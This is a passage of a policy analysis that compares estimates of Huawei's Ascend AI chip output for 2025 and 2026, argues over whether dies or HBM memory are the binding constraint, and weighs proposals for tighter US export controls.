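The lowest estimate came from the US government. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. He added that China was catching up quickly and that the number should not give anyone "a false sense of security", as Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports. When a congressman asked whether the figure covered all Chinese AI chips, Kessler confirmed that it referred to Huawei's production capacity, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*.

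CSIS reported that the TSMC dies were enough for a million 910Cs and that about 75% of these chips survive packaging. Their product, 750,000, appeared in press articles such as Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. People often attribute this figure to CSIS, but CSIS did not publish it.

| Source | Estimate | What it counts | Whose dies |
|---|---|---|---|
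| Commerce Department, via Bloomberg Law | 200,000 or fewer | Huawei's capacity to make Ascend chips in 2025 | Not stated |
| CSIS, as multiplied out by Zafar | About 750,000 | Finished 910Cs obtainable from a stock of dies, over no set period | TSMC |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Finished Ascends of all types in 2025 | TSMC and SMIC |
| Patel and colleagues | 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below, for all products | SMIC |

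The second and third figures are similar mostly by coincidence. One covers what Huawei could make from a stockpile, however long that took, while the other covers a single year and includes 910Bs and SMIC's dies.

Patel and colleagues call the Commerce figure "significantly off the mark". The department has not explained its method, but it could easily have reached such a number by counting only SMIC's dies. With CSIS's figures of 20,000 wafers a month, 80 dies per wafer and a 20% yield, SMIC could make 3.8 million good dies a year if it made nothing else. A tenth of that capacity would give Huawei 384,000 AI dies, enough for 192,000 910Cs before packaging losses. This is only a guess at what the department did, but it shows that the official figure could be roughly right about domestic production and still be far too low for the number of chips Huawei could deliver.

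The tenth in that example is the most fragile assumption. SMIC's advanced lines also make processors for Huawei's phones and chips for other customers, and small phone dies are more profitable while yields are poor. CSIS's sources expected SMIC to reach 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025, close to SemiAnalysis's 45,000. Even at a 20% yield, 50,000 wafers would give 800,000 good Ascend dies a month if SMIC made nothing else, so a modest change in Huawei's priorities can change the estimate by hundreds of thousands of chips a year. Yield is also disputed. The Financial Times reported about 40% in February 2025, but CSIS's sources rejected that figure, perhaps because it included dies that work at reduced performance.

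In December 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary about the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The committee cited reporting that estimates of Huawei's production capacity had factored into the decision.

### The case that memory is the binding constraint

In March 2025, CSIS still saw processor production as the bottleneck. SMIC had enough lithography machines but was short of American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. It made up much of the shortage by buying equipment that other Chinese factories had imported to make older chips, some of it never used. CSIS's sources thought Huawei had enough HBM for at least a year.

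Six months later, Patel and colleagues argued that memory had become the limit. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, in addition to the TSMC stock. They thought many of these dies would go unused for lack of HBM, and calculated that with unlimited memory Huawei would have made 1.175 million chips that year instead of 805,000. They also noted that in trade talks Beijing had asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

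Some of their numbers are loose. They write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies per month, but that many wafers have room for only 1.6 million, even with a perfect yield. The claim works if they meant "per year". It's also unclear why only 1.175 million chips would be finished when SMIC alone would supply dies for almost 1.5 million, though packaging losses might explain the gap.

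The main argument still holds despite these problems. A shortage of dies is partly Huawei's choice, because it can give up phone processors to make more of them, but it can't do the same for HBM. Once the foreign stock is gone, Huawei depends on smuggling and on CXMT, which Patel and colleagues expected to supply only a small part of what Huawei could use in 2026. They consider slower kinds of memory unsuitable for large-scale work with leading language models.

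Patel and colleagues conclude that the controls have been effective, since China had more dies than it could use. Huawei's output supports the opposite reading. The company shipped about 1.3 million Ascends in two years, using dies that the rules should have kept from it and memory that China bought before the expected rules took effect. CSIS compares the handling of HBM to debating a surprise attack and then deciding to attack without the surprise.

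The critical reading has more support for the period up to the end of 2025. By SemiAnalysis's own figures, the memory shortage kept Huawei from making 370,000 chips in 2025, far fewer than the number that got through the controls. This comparison understates the effect of the controls as a whole, because it assumes unlimited memory but keeps the limits on chipmaking tools and foreign foundries. The case for the memory controls depends mainly on how fast CXMT, which the United States left off the Entity List, can make HBM once the stockpile runs out.

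## Grunewald's estimates for 2026 and how others compare

Grunewald published two sets of estimates on Chinese AI chips in early 2026. The AI Frontiers article with Akula, dated 2 February, estimates how much HBM China can make and proposes tighter controls on it. Grunewald's post *Where will China get its compute in 2026?* forecasts how much AI computing power China will acquire during the year from domestic production, legal imports, smuggling, and Ascend chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei through front companies.

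The post does not count chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because they don't own them. Those chips could add a great deal. Grunewald expected one cluster in Southeast Asia, built by Oracle and used by TikTok's owner ByteDance, to reach perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer. (A B300-equivalent is the computing power of one B300, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2025.)

### More dies than memory

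Grunewald's estimate of die production starts from 60,000 wafers a month, the capacity that Patel and colleagues forecast for SMIC's advanced lines in 2026. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of these wafers and uses half of its share for AI chips. A wafer has room for about 80 dies of 666 mm², the size used in the 910C, and about 47% of them work:

60,000 × 12 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 80 × 0.47 ≈ 10 million dies

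The full model has a median of 9.4 million. Ten million dies would be enough for 5 million 910Cs, before packaging losses.

The memory would run out long before that. Grunewald and Akula guess that Chinese companies can make about 7 million stacks of HBM in 2026, mostly HBM3. With eight stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 70%, the result is

7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 600,000 chips

Their article calls the 7 million "dies", but the calculation only works if they are stacks. At eight memory dies per stack, 7 million dies would be enough for fewer than 80,000 chips. SemiAnalysis forecast far fewer stacks from CXMT, about 2 million, which gives 175,000 chips by the same method.

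Several assumptions about dies look generous. CSIS's sources put SMIC's yield on these dies at about 20%, not 47%. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend, versus three months for similar chips at TSMC. Most chips finished in 2026 would therefore come from wafers started when SMIC had less capacity. With a 20% yield and 45,000 wafers a month, the total falls to about 3.2 million dies. But 7 million stacks are enough for only 1.75 million dies, and 2 million stacks are enough for 500,000. Dies would become the limit only if SMIC also gave AI chips a much smaller share of its capacity than Grunewald assumes.

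Grunewald gives the two memory forecasts equal weight and gets a median estimate for domestic Ascend production of 40,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 25,000 to 200,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's late 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), finds that the best American chips have about five times the rated computing power of the 910C. At that ratio, the median equals about 200,000 910Cs.

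Grunewald forecasts 320,000 B300-equivalents from all routes combined, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. The central estimate is enough to train about six models on the scale of xAI's Grok 4 at once. Legally imported Nvidia H200s make up about 60% of the total and domestic Ascends about 25%.

These numbers do not seem to fit together, because 40,000 is only an eighth of 320,000. Grunewald likely calculated the shares from means and the quantities from medians. When a forecast has a long upper tail, its mean is well above its median. The simple average of 175,000 and 600,000 chips is close to 390,000, or nearly 80,000 B300-equivalents, which is about a quarter of 320,000. Even if this inference is wrong, the 40,000 calls for caution, because the average outcome in Grunewald's forecast is probably about twice as high.

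### Why Epoch AI's total is so much larger

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, more than seven times Grunewald's median. It bases this total on where the memory for each type of chip would come from.

The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor dies but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill, the stage of inference in which the model processes the user's request. The 950DT is for training and for decoding, the stage in which the model generates its answer and has to read its stored parameters repeatedly. The 950DT has four HBM stacks and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, compared with 1.6 for the 950PR.

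The table converts Epoch AI's four groups of chips into Grunewald's unit, treating a 910C as a fifth of a B300 and a 950 as about 64% of a 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number of chips | B300-equivalents, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, possibly from CXMT | 750,000 | 95,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 85,000 |
| 950DT | New HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 | 30,000 |
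| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 10,000 |

The total of about 220,000 is just above the top of Grunewald's 90% interval. Most of the gap comes from the first two rows. Grunewald's calculation assumes that every chip needs HBM and that the HBM is newly made in China. The 950PR is an exception to the first assumption, and the 910Cs are exceptions to the second. The third row covers the chips Grunewald was estimating, and the two forecasts there are close, at 30,000 and 40,000.

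Some of that agreement is luck. If four in five 950DTs survive packaging, as Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's earlier chips, Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips implies a Chinese HBM supply of only about 1.5 million stacks, compared with SemiAnalysis's 2 million and the 7 million in AI Frontiers. Epoch AI gets a similar number of chips from fewer stacks because a 950DT needs half as many as a 910C.

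The difference between 1.5 million and 7 million stacks may be mostly about timing. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM capacity to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only in December, and then applies its five-month production lag. Without these two choices, its estimate for 2026 would be four times as high, at about 6 million stacks, which is close to Grunewald and Akula's figure. If timing does explain the difference, CXMT's expansion would raise output much more in 2027 than in 2026.

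The other rows are less certain. Epoch AI took the figure of 750,000 950PRs from a press report of Huawei's plans. Its total matches a separate report in the Wall Street Journal that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but this is weak confirmation because half of the total comes from Huawei's plans.

Epoch AI estimates the stockpile by assuming that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million foreign stacks and subtracting what Huawei's earlier chips used. The remainder is enough for 280,000 910Cs if 80% of chips survive packaging. At Grunewald's 70%, Huawei would have used more stacks in 2025 and would lose more of what was left, so the same calculation gives about 150,000. The smuggling figures are even less reliable. Epoch AI derived them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, which it converted into memory at an assumed price, and calls them "highly speculative".

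McGuire avoids most of these questions by testing whether Huawei could catch up even with implausibly high output. In the median case, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, a million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The high case doubles these figures. Huawei's total computing power would still be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 is between the two cases, and its estimate of Huawei's share is also a little under 4%.

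McGuire's high case of 800,000 chips in 2025 was less extreme than intended. McGuire describes it as double the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had already forecast 805,000, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. McGuire also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which looks like a mix-up with its forecast of how many chips Chinese HBM could support in 2026. This mistake makes the median case too low but has little effect on the main conclusion, because by McGuire's calculation even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output.

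Both analysts expect the gap to last, although HBM supply explains less of it over time. In Epoch AI's model, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from 2.7 to 9 times Huawei's. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. If it could also smuggle ten times that much HBM, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach about 11%.

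### Evidence from late 2026

Huawei has not published its Ascend output for 2026, but its expected revenue offers a rough check on the estimates. According to Tom's Hardware, the company expected about $12 billion from AI chips that year. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that at the start of the year a 950PR cost about 60,000 yuan (about $9,000) and a 910C about 90,000. At those prices, Epoch AI's 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs would bring in about $12.5 billion, while Grunewald's 200,000 910Cs would bring in less than $3 billion. Huawei's revenue figure is a forecast and may include more than chips, but it suggests that the company was planning for something like a million units.

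Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" built from 910Cs, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each is Huawei's standard 384-chip system, together they contain at least 384,000 910Cs. Huawei could have made most of these chips in 2025, so the figure doesn't help much in choosing between the forecasts for 2026.

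The Ascend 950 reached customers more slowly. Huawei planned to open its 950 cloud service in China on 30 September and elsewhere on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). It promised the 950DT only for the fourth quarter, which leaves little time to ship the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Huawei also brought the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

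Prices point to a severe shortage. By September, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT, 20–50% more than two months earlier. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which the 950DT would have matched the B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar. At the new price, it offers about half as much.

Reuters' sources attribute the price rises to the cost of HBM, which Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy on the grey market for several times what buyers elsewhere pay. But the price of the 950PR, which probably contains no HBM, also rose by about 30%, to more than 80,000 yuan. Other memory had become expensive too, and customers who can't get a 950DT may be bidding for whatever Huawei can deliver. The price rises are therefore clearer evidence that China is short of AI chips than they are for any particular estimate of its HBM output.

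Direct evidence about CXMT's HBM is scarce. In February, Grunewald and Akula wrote that CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean firms first produced in 2016, and was reportedly skipping a generation to work on HBM3. Huawei has given its new memory its own brand names without saying who makes it or where. In June, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) wrote in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT's stock market listing would probably be the largest by any Chinese chip company. The listing could pay for more capacity, but new factories would come too late to affect output in 2026. Chipmakers' reliance on the grey market in September suggests that CXMT was not close to making 7 million stacks a year.

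The forecast of H200 imports was less accurate. It put them at 60 per cent of 320,000 B300-equivalents, or roughly 750,000 H200s. That was a reasonable guess about what Washington would allow. Ten Chinese companies were approved to buy up to about 100,000 chips each, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). But the first deliveries arrived only in August, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

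According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each by November, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped shipping them, without saying whether it would resume. Those sales can't include all the chips in Hong Kong, since each would then have cost only $4,000.

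If Beijing releases the stored chips, Grunewald's forecast for this route will look fairly accurate, though the chips will have arrived later than expected. Otherwise, China will have received less than a tenth of what Grunewald forecast. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian trade report, says Huawei's Eric Xu has claimed that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips in China. Huawei based this claim on its own data and admits that Nvidia's share is hard to measure, but the claim is consistent with the small number of H200s on the mainland. Grunewald had expected H200s to supply more than twice as much computing power as domestic Ascends.

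McGuire also misjudged the Chinese government. In late 2025, China was refusing to import the H20, a much weaker Nvidia chip, and McGuire called this "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better ones. The US then offered better chips, and China restricted those too.

### Proposals for tighter controls

Grunewald and Akula want the United States to put CXMT on the Entity List, along with packaging companies that work with Huawei. Because Tokyo Electron depends heavily on Chinese customers, they suggest that the United States either help it find other buyers or persuade Japan to change its export law. As a last resort, the United States could withdraw Japan's exemption from the December 2024 rules. They also propose that the Netherlands stop ASML from servicing the lithography machines it has sold to China, and ideally end sales of the remaining immersion models.

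Another target is hybrid bonding, a way of joining layers of silicon through their copper contacts without solder. It makes HBM stacks thinner, and future generations of HBM will probably need it. Huawei also plans to use it to stack processor dies, so a restriction could slow China's progress in both memory and processors. Epoch AI finds that the controls still don't cover most of the necessary machines. Besi, a leading Dutch supplier, saw China's share of its sales rise from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. If governments debate this restriction for as long as they debated the one on HBM, Chinese companies will have time to stockpile again.

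Grunewald and Akula would accept less agreement with allies in order to act faster, and would announce new rules with as little warning as possible. To catch smugglers, they propose warning packaging companies about orders in which the HBM would be easy to remove, rewarding whistleblowers, and increasing the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget by 60%. The budget may matter most, because new rules would help little if the bureau can't enforce the existing ones.

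Critics of the controls say the controls speed up domestic production by giving Chinese chipmakers a captive market. The Trump administration partly relied on this reasoning when it approved H200 sales to China, hoping that Chinese companies with access to Nvidia's chips would buy fewer from Huawei. Grunewald and Akula think HBM controls fit this strategy because the controls limit how many competing chips Huawei can make. McGuire rejects the premise, arguing that China's demand for computing power so far exceeds its supply that imported chips would add to Huawei's output without replacing it. McGuire adds that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in a year until at least 2028.

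Events in 2026 weaken the objection, at least for finished chips. The US government allowed sales to China, but the Chinese government mostly blocked them, so Huawei would have had its captive market even without American controls. Huawei was also selling everything it could make. More demand could raise its prices, and so its profits and investment, but couldn't increase the supply of HBM that year.

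The objection is stronger for software. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia's programming tools improved because leading AI companies used them heavily and exposed their faults. Export controls push Chinese developers onto Ascends, where they can help Huawei improve its tools in the same way. That process is far from complete. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.
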